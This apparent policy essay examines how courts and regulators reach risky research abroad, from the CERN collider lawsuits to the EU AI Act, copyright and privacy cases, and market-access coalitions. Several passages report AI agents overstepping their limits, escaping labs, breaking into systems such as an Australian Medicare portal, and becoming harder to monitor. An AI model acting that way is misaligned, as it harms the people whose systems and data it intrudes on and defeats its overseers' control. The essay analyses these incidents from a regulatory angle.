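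Another application went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states. It named Austria, a member of CERN, and asked for interim measures, which are emergency orders that apply until a case is decided. According to Johnson, the court refused them in August 2008 in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. A reader comment beneath Cuniberti's article quotes a press report in which a spokeswoman said that the applicants could continue with the rest of the case. When Cartlidge wrote in February 2010, none of the suits had produced a decision on the merits.

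The Zurich claimant sued Germany in the administrative court in Cologne, asking it to make the German government use its powers under international law to hold the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. CERN's immunity was no obstacle, because Germany was the defendant. Unlike the United States, Germany had a vote on CERN's council, but it was one vote in 20, and the council takes most decisions by simple majority. The Cologne court refused in September 2008, and the higher administrative court in Münster had rejected her appeals by December. She then complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the government was failing to protect her right to life.

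Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did not accept the complaint, but in BVerfG (2010) it set a demanding standard for such cases. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Where a scientific project might cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" proportions, scientific knowledge must practically rule it out. If specialists are discussing an intelligible way the disaster could happen, or cannot fully rule one out, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the activity itself. Citizens have to accept only the residual risks that no science could ever exclude.

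Frontier AI would probably fare worse under this standard than the collider did, since large shares of surveyed AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an extreme disaster. But the standard binds only the German state, and the court left the government to apply it. Judges may check that officials have considered all tenable scientific views, but may not settle a scientific dispute.

The claimant also had to show that a danger existed, and she failed to do so. She had relied on scattered warnings that nobody had disproved by experiment. The judges noted that even the scientists in the minority claimed only that their models had not been refuted, while the majority thought the assumptions behind those models impossible. As *Phys.org* reported in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she could not explain coherently what chain of events would lead to the disaster.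 The judges reasoned that if the state had to disprove every warning, it could not tell relevant warnings from mere prophecy.

The judges were more lenient about timing. A claimant normally has to finish the ordinary proceedings before going to the Constitutional Court, but they excused this claimant because the collider would reach the energy she feared before any final judgment. If she was right, that judgment would come too late to protect her rights.

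The ordinary proceedings ended in October 2012, when the Münster court rejected her case. Pappas, in *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, quotes an official statement that CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 showed that a hazard was impossible according to the state of science. So one court did reach a conclusion about the danger, but it relied on reports that CERN itself had commissioned.

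### CERN's safety case

The central argument in those reports relies on cosmic rays, which are particles from space. They have been hitting the Earth and every other body in the universe for billions of years, some with far more energy than the collider can produce. If collisions like these could create something that destroys a planet, the Earth and the other planets would no longer exist.

This simple version has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on in Geneva might be slow enough to stay. According to the 2003 review, black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody has observed. Some physicists thought this was not certain. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap with white dwarfs, the remains of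 burnt-out stars. Some white dwarfs are dense enough to trap even a fast-moving black hole, and astronomers can see that they still exist, so such black holes either do not form or do no damage. CERN's second review, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), drew on this work and found no risk from black holes, strangelets, magnetic monopoles or "vacuum bubbles", another hypothetical danger.

### Why Johnson wants judges to decide

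Johnson accepts that neither he nor a judge could check this physics, but he still thinks courts should hear such cases. If judges always find a procedural way out, outsiders cannot challenge a scientific community's consensus on the safety of its own work. But if judges grant an injunction whenever the science is too hard to follow, a frivolous objector can stop any sufficiently complicated project. Johnson wants a method that avoids both results, and he names intelligent machines among the technologies that might one day require it.

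American courts can forbid an activity because it is dangerous, even if it breaks no specific regulation, though they rarely do. Johnson's best precedent is a 1946 dispute in the Kentucky mountains. A coal company was removing the pillars of coal that held up its old tunnels, and a railway feared that the hillside would slide onto its track. The trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide would kill someone only if it came down at exactly the wrong moment. The appeal court reversed him, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." But landslides were a familiar danger, and both sides had experts who understood them.

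The usual legal tests work badly when the alleged harm is total and its probability is tiny. Under one test for a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until trial, a claimant must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply in their favour. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so that balance always favours the claimant. The judge then has to decide whether the questions are serious, and may have as little as ten days to do it. The US Supreme Court made this harder for claimants in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which requires irreparable harm to be likely, not merely possible, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe fails the test however terrible it is.

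Expert evidence raises other problems. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, federal judges screen scientific testimony by considering, among other things, whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether it is generally accepted. The only direct test of the claimants' theory was to run the collider. Peer review and general acceptance both favoured CERN, whose supporting paper had appeared in a leading physics journal while its critics' papers had not. Johnson gives this little weight because the physicists whose acceptance counts have a stake in the experiment, since CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research. That seems too dismissive, because a black hole that destroyed the Earth would also kill those physicists and their families.

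Cost-benefit analysis seems to offer a way round the experts, but its results depend almost entirely on what numbers go in. The standard formula multiplies the probability of an accident, *P*, by the size of the loss, *L*. If *L* is infinite, a probability of zero gives an expected loss of zero, while a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite one. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, avoided infinities when he analysed the Brookhaven collider. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and put its probability at one in 10 million a year for ten years:

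Net benefit = $2.1 billion (benefits) − $1.7 billion (costs) − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

On these figures the collider was not worth running. Posner admitted that he had made up his figure for the benefits, $250 million a year. Johnson raised it to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. With a more usual value of $5 million a life, the loss comes to $30 quadrillion, which at Posner's probability is an expected cost of $30 billion. All these inputs are defensible, so a judge would in effect decide the case by choosing among them.

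The probability itself has a further weakness. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) draws on work by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who pointed out that a calculated risk holds only if the calculation is right. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

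Mangano once estimated that if dangerous black holes were possible, a particular white dwarf would have had less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of surviving. Even if that makes the risk negligible when the safety argument is sound, there is still the risk if the argument is flawed. Johnson borrows error rates from other fields, where perhaps one paper in a hundred deserves retraction and one in ten contains faulty statistics. He adds that a flawed safety argument does not make an experiment dangerous.

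How much this matters depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody can measure. Suppose the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. If disaster would then have a one-in-a-million chance, the combined chance is one in 100 million. At Posner's figure of $600 trillion, the expected loss is $6 million, which is trivial beside the collider's cost. If disaster would instead have a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected loss is $6 billion, about as much as the whole machine cost. A judge cannot tell from error rates in medical journals which of these estimates is closer.

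### Judging the institution

Johnson therefore suggests that a judge examine the people and organisation behind a safety case. Courts are used to questions about motive and carelessness. He sorts the possible failings into four kinds: the underlying theory may be wrong, the scientists may have misapplied it, group loyalty or wishful thinking may have misled them, or self-interest may have swayed them.

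He thought this reflected badly on CERN. Its physicists had changed their reasons for confidence several times. In 1999 the scientists reviewing the Brookhaven machine said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction in Geneva, might make one if space has hidden extra dimensions. A respected physicist questioned the 2003 evaporation argument about a year after it appeared. Engineers had made mistakes too. One of the collider's magnet units failed violently in a 2007 test because of a design error that four engineering reviews had missed, and a bad electrical connection damaged 53 more units soon after the start-up in 2008.

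The reviewers also became less independent. Cartlidge reports that all but one member of the 2003 safety group came from outside CERN, while the 2008 group had only one outsider. Johnson counts no outsiders in the 2008 group because all five members worked in CERN's theory division, though their report lists a Moscow institute as one member's permanent address. Giddings, who co-wrote the paper the group relied on, already had a visiting post at CERN arranged. CERN's chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* that the laboratory instructed its officials to call the probability of disaster zero, not "very small". John Ellis, one of the 2008 reviewers, told Cartlidge that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", but that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate the collider's safety.

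Another of Johnson's tests is to compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about risks other people take. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that a dangerous black hole was so unlikely that everyone could ignore it. In the same book, she argued that bankers had caused the financial crisis by ignoring unlikely events and trusting experts with conflicts of interest. She noticed the tension and wrote that she did not quite know how to resolve it.

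This kind of review would also work for AI companies, whose own staff write most of their safety cases and whose finances depend on the conclusions. A court could ask who tested a model, who could have delayed its release and what happened to employees who objected, without having to understand the model's weights. However, the review cannot show whether a system is dangerous, because an organisation with poor habits can still be right about safety, as CERN seems to have been. A finding against the institution would justify an independent review more readily than a permanent ban. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist who found flaws in earlier collider safety studies, proposed a similar check without the courts. Independent experts would assess an experiment before anyone built it, and it would go ahead only if the risk was below an agreed level.

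### What the physicists and judges replied

Ellis said that Johnson's article read like the prosecution in a courtroom drama, and that each new speculation about colliders "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument". His reply weakens Johnson's account of abandoned safety arguments, because the most important argument stayed in place while others came and went. The cosmic-ray argument also depends less on new theory than the evaporation argument did, because we can observe that stars have survived. But it had to be repaired in 2008 using evidence from white dwarfs, so CERN's physicists did learn something from a review that Ellis considered unnecessary. Developers of frontier AI can't make a comparable argument, because there is no natural record of billions of highly capable AI systems that did no harm.

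Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, objected to deciding the matter in court because an adversarial trial gives each side equal time even if one has almost no scientific support. He did not want the fate of a project to rest on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact", and he thought that judges would have to understand the science fully. Johnson's method is meant to let judges rule without that understanding, but Ellis doubted that a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, said that its safety work had already undergone rigorous review, including peer review, and that the committee that endorsed it was made up of outside scientists.

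The Atlantic Legal Foundation called Wagner's suit an attempt at a "judicial veto" of valuable research. Judges have long worried about imposing such vetoes. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop a builder from blasting rock, although he had already damaged the house next door, because a ban would end all public improvements in the city. The German constitutional judges made a similar argument about physics, where some claims are always in dispute.

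The risk of wrongly stopping a project grows with the number of courts that can each stop it. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to vetoes, because the outcome depends on the most alarmed judge. If courts in all 20 of CERN's member states could have halted the collider, each with an independent 5 percent chance of doing so wrongly, the chance that at least one would have stopped it is about 64 percent. Giving every country's courts power over every foreign AI project would create the same problem on a larger scale, but relying on a single court with good evidence and power over the developer would not.

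### What a claimant would need

To get a decision on whether an activity abroad is too dangerous, a claimant would need:

- **A defendant who controls the activity and has no immunity.** Wagner sued agencies that did not run the collider, and the Zurich claimant sued a laboratory that Swiss judges could not try. Private AI developers have no treaty immunity, which gives suits against them a better start.
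- **A law against the danger itself.** A duty to write a report, like the one in NEPA, can at most delay a project. A safety standard with legal force would be much stronger, and so would a court willing to follow the Kentucky railway case.
- **A coherent account of how the harm would happen,** with written evidence from qualified people. A record of similar accidents would help. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are evidence of that kind for intrusions into computer systems, though much weaker evidence for human extinction.
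- **An order that would work where the activity takes place.** The court must be able to enforce it against the developer directly or rely on authorities in the developer's home state to do so.
- **A ruling before the harm occurs.** CERN started its collider while the Hawaiian judge was still considering the case. An AI developer can begin a training run without telling anyone, so a claimant would also need some way of finding out about it.
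- **A judge willing to examine the safety case,** with access to the developer's internal records and advice from experts who do not depend on the developer for their careers.

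## How national law reaches AI developers abroad

A government can set the terms on which foreign companies sell to its residents, and frontier AI developers want paying customers in almost every country. CERN, by contrast, sold nothing to the people who feared its collider, so their governments had no trade with it to cut off. The European Union has gone furthest in setting terms for foreign AI developers with its AI Act, which is extraterritorial, meaning that it applies to some conduct outside the EU.

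### Whom the EU AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name, even free of charge. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and companies elsewhere if people in the EU use what their systems produce. For example, a Brazilian firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for a Spanish employer would have to comply.

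The EU's AI Act applies to OpenAI because the company offers its models to people in Europe. It would not apply merely because an experiment in San Francisco might hurt Europeans. Supplying a product in Europe is conduct on European territory, so the EU has a firm legal basis for jurisdiction and does not have to rely on effects alone. Most developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, which gives officials a point of contact.

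The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which the largest runs now exceed many times over.

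The European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Because the limit depends on worldwide turnover, a developer cannot lower it by doing little business in Europe.

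### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some covered safety, security and outside evaluation of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. In an interview reported in the Swiss article *KI-Angriffe*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests.

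After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent questions and was assessing the answers.

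Even without issuing a fine, the EU has learned more than Australia did. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reported that in July both companies briefed the Commission on their test incidents before making them public. The Australian government did not receive an email about the Medicare breach until four weeks after OpenAI had written it up. The EU's large market and known regulator probably explain part of the difference. But the companies were about to announce the July incidents anyway, and the Commission still had to ask how many others there had been.

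### Models that are not yet for sale

The Act starts to apply when a company offers a model in Europe, so it is weakest before that point. Its definition of "general-purpose AI model", reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 also exempts military and national security uses and scientific research, according to INNOQ's summary, *Article 2 Scope*. If the internal model behind the Medicare breach had broken into a Spanish health portal instead, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not yet apply to the model.

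The Commission can answer with Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources described the summer's incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes so long as people's rights are unaffected, but a break-in that exposes personal records would affect those rights. The exemption for testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though a developer would reply that it had planned a laboratory test and that the agent left the laboratory by accident.

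Much depends on whether the company later sells the model in Europe. If it does, the Commission can ask how the company developed the model and treat an earlier escape as evidence of poor risk management. If it never does, the Commission would have the harder task of showing that the escape breached a duty attached to another model already on the market. Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but the definition makes that doubtful for a model its developer has no plans to release. The EU's courts would make the final decision, and they have not yet ruled on the point. Meanwhile, a developer has some reason to keep its most capable system for internal use, speeding up its own research without releasing the system as a product.

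### A court that can hear a case may have no law to apply

Two copyright cases show that the location of training can decide a dispute. Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that Stability had taken 12 million pictures from Getty's website without permission to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability is a London company, so an English court could clearly hear a case against it. But copyright is territorial, so English law forbids copying only if it happens in the United Kingdom.

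Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures, but said it had done so abroad, on Amazon's computers. Some of its staff worked in Britain, so Getty tried to show that some of the copying had happened there. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, the complexity of the training and Stability's thin records made it difficult to work out what had happened where. Stability's witnesses then gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had run on servers outside Britain, and Getty dropped the claim.

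Getty still argued that offering the finished model to British users amounted to importing unlawful copies. In November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this because the model does not store or reproduce the pictures. She found some trademark infringement, since Getty's watermark had appeared in a few generated images, but called that finding "extremely limited in scope" (Castanet, *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*). Getty got permission to appeal on what counts as an infringing copy. The judge who granted it saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

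A win for Getty might change little. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of the model enters Britain. The weights behind the web version stay on servers abroad, so Stability could presumably keep serving British users from there. A developer could likewise escape a safety law that forbade dangerous training "in the United Kingdom" by renting computers in another country, without moving any employees. The EU tried to avoid this problem in the AI Act, whose preamble says that a provider selling in the Union needs a policy for respecting EU copyright law wherever the training took place.

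OpenAI made a similar argument in Ontario, Canada, where the *Toronto Star* and other news publishers sued it for copying their articles. OpenAI said that it was not located in the province, did no business there, and had collected the articles and trained its models elsewhere, according to Meridian Source's *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*. It wanted the case heard in the United States. On 7 November 2025 Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice refused to dismiss the case. Her decision, *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), lists ten OpenAI companies as defendants. Wolanski and Taillieu's *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use* reports that she found she had jurisdiction over six of them.

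The judge did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covers what OpenAI did, as the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) stresses. The publishers can now argue their case in Toronto, but they can still lose because the copying happened in another country. JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem* goes further than the judge did when it calls the ruling a warning to any foreign company whose products affect Canadian users or Canadian intellectual property.

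Someone hurt by an AI accident would often be better placed to sue at home than Getty or the publishers were, because when the damage is local, a court has a local event to judge even if the training and the engineers were overseas. Getty complained about an act that happened on Amazon's machines abroad, whereas the Medicare agent wrote a file to a server in Australia.

### Fines that nobody pays

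Clearview AI, an American company, has copied more than 60 billion photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool for finding a face among them. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands ruled that this broke the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and fined the company nearly €100 million in total, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. Several also ordered it to stop handling Europeans' data.

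CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* says that Clearview did not contest most of these decisions and did not pay. The claim comes mainly from noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has pursued the company since 2021 and is not a neutral source, but no regulator appears to have contradicted it. Clearview has no office in the Union, so authorities have little to seize there, and it has no European sales for a regulator to block.

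In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, which punishes some breaches of the GDPR as crimes. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) calls the complaint a test of whether criminal law can work where fines have had limited success. A conviction could make European travel risky for the managers, who could be arrested as the French officer of the *Lotus* was after he came ashore, but it would not let Austrian police arrest them in New York.

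Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal found in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Court of Appeal hearing a year later, where the two sides were still arguing about whether the law applied to Clearview.

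The British rules cover a foreign company if its handling of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview says it only collects and organises pictures, and that any monitoring is done by its clients. The Commissioner calls the collection itself monitoring, and has quoted Clearview's advertising about "human activities and behavioral trends", as Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports. If the judges agree with the Commissioner, Clearview loses. If they decide that only the clients monitor anyone, they must ask whether Clearview's work is closely enough connected to that monitoring, and then whether the company is exempt because those clients are foreign states. Its lawyer said that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined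 the case, argues that a private company cannot claim a foreign government's protection. An AI developer that worked only for its own country's armed forces would have good reason to try the same defence.

Companies with a local office also leave fines unpaid. Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Google, Meta and TikTok because their European bases are in Dublin, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish courts must confirm a fine before it falls due, which can take years. But Google has offices, bank accounts and customers in Ireland, so it will have to pay if it loses. The large AI developers are in a position much closer to Google's than to Clearview's. The hardest companies to reach would be small ones that release model weights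 for free and sell nothing in Europe.

### Rules made in the home state

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, whether or not they sell them. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This reporting duty covers the period before release, when the EU's power to regulate is most in doubt.

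However, California's law imposes only light duties on developers. It does not let the state stop a training run, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on chips. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the events that qualify involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably would not have qualified.

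New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cuts the reporting time to 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers. All of these state laws are vulnerable to federal challenge, because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to contest state AI laws in court.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force. Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The bill sets penalties of up to $250,000 per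 violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost a developer about $91 million. Other members of Congress have proposed that developers build a "kill switch" to shut down a model in an emergency. These proposals have had better prospects since Democrats won both houses in November, though Trump can veto any bill until January 2029.

An American law could control training directly, because American inspectors can enter the building where a training run is under way, but the legislators who write it answer to American voters. California's definition of catastrophe does not require the 50 victims to be Californian, so on paper the law also protects Australians. However, it lets officials share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor and the federal government, and makes no provision for informing the Australian government. Australians also could not vote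 against California legislators who weakened the law.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI also focus on the domestic market. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude research and development that has not led to such a service. Other Chinese laws would have to cover a Chinese developer that serves only users abroad or tests an agent on the open internet.

### Whether EU rules spread

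European officials often hope that companies will apply EU rules everywhere because it is cheaper than maintaining separate versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this practice the Brussels effect. It depends on whether a company can sell different versions in different countries. A carmaker can sell a cleaner engine in one country and a dirtier one in another, but a frontier model is so expensive to train that a developer generally sells the same one everywhere. Once a company has tested that model for biological risks to comply with EU rules, users in Kenya benefit too.

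There is some evidence that the EU's rules influence companies and governments elsewhere. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Governments have also copied parts of the EU's approach. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users and requires larger foreign companies to name a local representative.

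The signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed. Meta refused to sign, and X accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies can also sometimes split their markets. Meta's licence for some Llama models that handle images excluded companies based in the EU, although European users could still use products built on those models. The EU has meanwhile postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. California could have copied the European text but chose a much more limited law.

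The case for a Brussels effect is therefore strongest for tests on a finished model and weak for features that a company can switch off by country. There is almost no evidence yet on whether the effect extends to conduct inside the laboratory, and the proceedings that the Commission is reportedly planning would be the first real test.

### Making access to many markets conditional

Regulators should have more influence over AI developers abroad if several countries set joint conditions for market access than if one large market acts alone. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose such an arrangement in a Project Syndicate commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to admit a frontier model to their combined markets only after mandatory pre-deployment testing and an independent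 audit. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr hope to have an agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

The economies on their list are together somewhat larger than the American one, which gives the plan some promise, but a developer would compare the cost of a condition with its profits from those countries. To use invented figures, if they brought it €4 billion a year in profit, it would accept tests and audits that cost €500 million. It would leave if it were required to halt frontier training and expected to lose €10 billion by falling behind rivals. Conditions on market access can therefore get developers to take a good deal of care, but probably not to stop training frontier models. A developer that left could also still have an accident that harmed the countries it had left. A developer would need the coalition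 even less if it had enough American customers, or if its model was valuable enough for the company's own research.

Keeping the group together may be harder than forming it. If Japan, Brazil and Europe insist on an audit, India gets a safer model without demanding anything itself, and it could offer companies quicker approval in exchange for a data centre. This is the free-rider problem again, and the temptation to free-ride grows as models become more useful. Not every country would need to join, though. Because one good test serves them all, the EU and two or three large partners might be enough to make testing worthwhile for a developer.

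Regulators can see that a chatbot is on sale, but they cannot tell from outside whether its developer has an untested agent running on the internet, and nobody in the Australian government saw the one in the Medicare portal. The coalition could apply its condition to the company instead of the product, barring a developer from selling any model unless auditors could inspect all its large training runs. The United States can similarly refuse imports from a foreign drug factory that turns away US inspectors. Auditors would still need a way to check what the company showed them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticises the AI Act for relying on providers' own declarations for its most demanding duties, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Neither inspections nor a sales ban would do much to keep out published weights, which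 people inside the coalition could still download.

American retaliation is the most immediate obstacle. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google in July 2026, under competition rules unrelated to AI safety, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". According to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*, EU officials reply that the rules apply equally to every company doing business in the Union. A joint rule would at least be harder to punish, because Washington would have to retaliate against all the participating countries at once. But Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence, and they might decide that auditing a chatbot is not worth risking that protection.

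The midterm results have encouraged Brussels. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, sees a chance to discuss global AI rules with the new Congress, though she expects it to take time, according to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report. But Congress cannot stop a president from threatening tariffs. American companies could also make threats, because hospitals, banks and ministries in the coalition would by then rely on the models their governments were proposing to shut out.

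## What funders and chip suppliers can control

Besides customers, an AI developer needs money and chips for its training runs. Whoever supplies them could refuse to do so unless the developer takes precautions, even without jurisdiction over the developer.

Paying for a project, having a legal say in it and being able to stop it are separate powers. At CERN, the United States helped to pay for the collider without getting a vote, while Germany had a vote but could not have used it to stop the collider. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by November 2023, yet it had no seat on the board and learned only minutes in advance that the directors were dismissing Sam Altman. Microsoft had no legal power to reverse the dismissal, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, which could have ruined OpenAI. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and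 Altman was back in charge within five days.

The argument for working through suppliers is that a developer that cannot do without an input has to accept the supplier's terms, which could include safety tests, inspections or a pause. This works only if the input is scarce and no other supplier offers it on easier terms. The supplier must also want restraint more than the sale, and be able to check whether the developer keeps its promises.

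Suppose a public lender offers a developer $1 billion at 4 percent interest, and the next cheapest loan costs 7 percent. Losing the public loan would cost the developer $30 million a year, so the developer will accept a safety condition that costs less than that and switch lenders if it costs more. A funder's influence therefore depends on how hard the funder is to replace, which may have little to do with how much money it provides.

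### Conditions on public money

In *Friends of the Earth v. Mosbacher*, two environmental groups and four American cities tried to influence oil, gas and coal projects abroad by suing two federal agencies that lent to or insured them, the Export-Import Bank and the Overseas Private Investment Corporation. The claimants said the agencies had put more than $32 billion into fossil fuels in about ten years without the study of climate effects that NEPA required. The judge ruled in 2005 that the claimants had standing, which Walter Wagner lacked in the collider case, but his main ruling in 2007 gave neither side a complete victory. In a 2009 settlement, the bank agreed to consider carbon dioxide emissions when it assessed fossil fuel projects. The other agency set a goal of cutting emissions from its projects by a fifth over ten years.

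The settlement changed how two lenders used their money, but it gave the cities no say over any oilfield, and an oilfield's owners could borrow elsewhere. A gas project in Mozambique later showed how easily a large company can replace a public lender. When Britain and the Netherlands withdrew about $2.2 billion of support in December 2025, the French company leading the project, TotalEnergies, and its partners put in their own money instead. The Export-Import Bank had approved a $4.7 billion loan for the project that March.

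Research on dangerous viruses depends much more on public money, but funders struggle to enforce their conditions abroad. Between 2014 and 2019, the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China received about $600,000 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. EcoHealth had to tell the NIH at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. In August 2021, almost two years late, EcoHealth submitted a report on an experiment that seemed to exceed that limit, though it denied breaking the condition. The NIH asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and never got them. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from its funding for ten years, but by then the institute had been working without American money for some time.

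In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and in any country without adequate oversight. Such research makes a pathogen more infectious or deadly. The order also paused this research in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

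The NIH told grant holders to identify affected projects by the end of June 2025, and in July it suspended dozens of them. Scientists objected that some of these, including tuberculosis studies, were not dangerous in the order's sense. The White House science office then missed its September deadline for the new policy. The order also called for a plan to cover research that receives no federal money, because funding conditions do not apply to it.

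### Who pays for frontier AI

Withdrawing every US federal grant would barely slow a frontier AI developer. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Tom's Hardware later put the four companies' plans at about $725 billion. US federal agencies outside the military have budgeted roughly $3 billion a year for all AI research, less than half a percent of either figure, though much of the companies' spending is on serving customers rather than training models.

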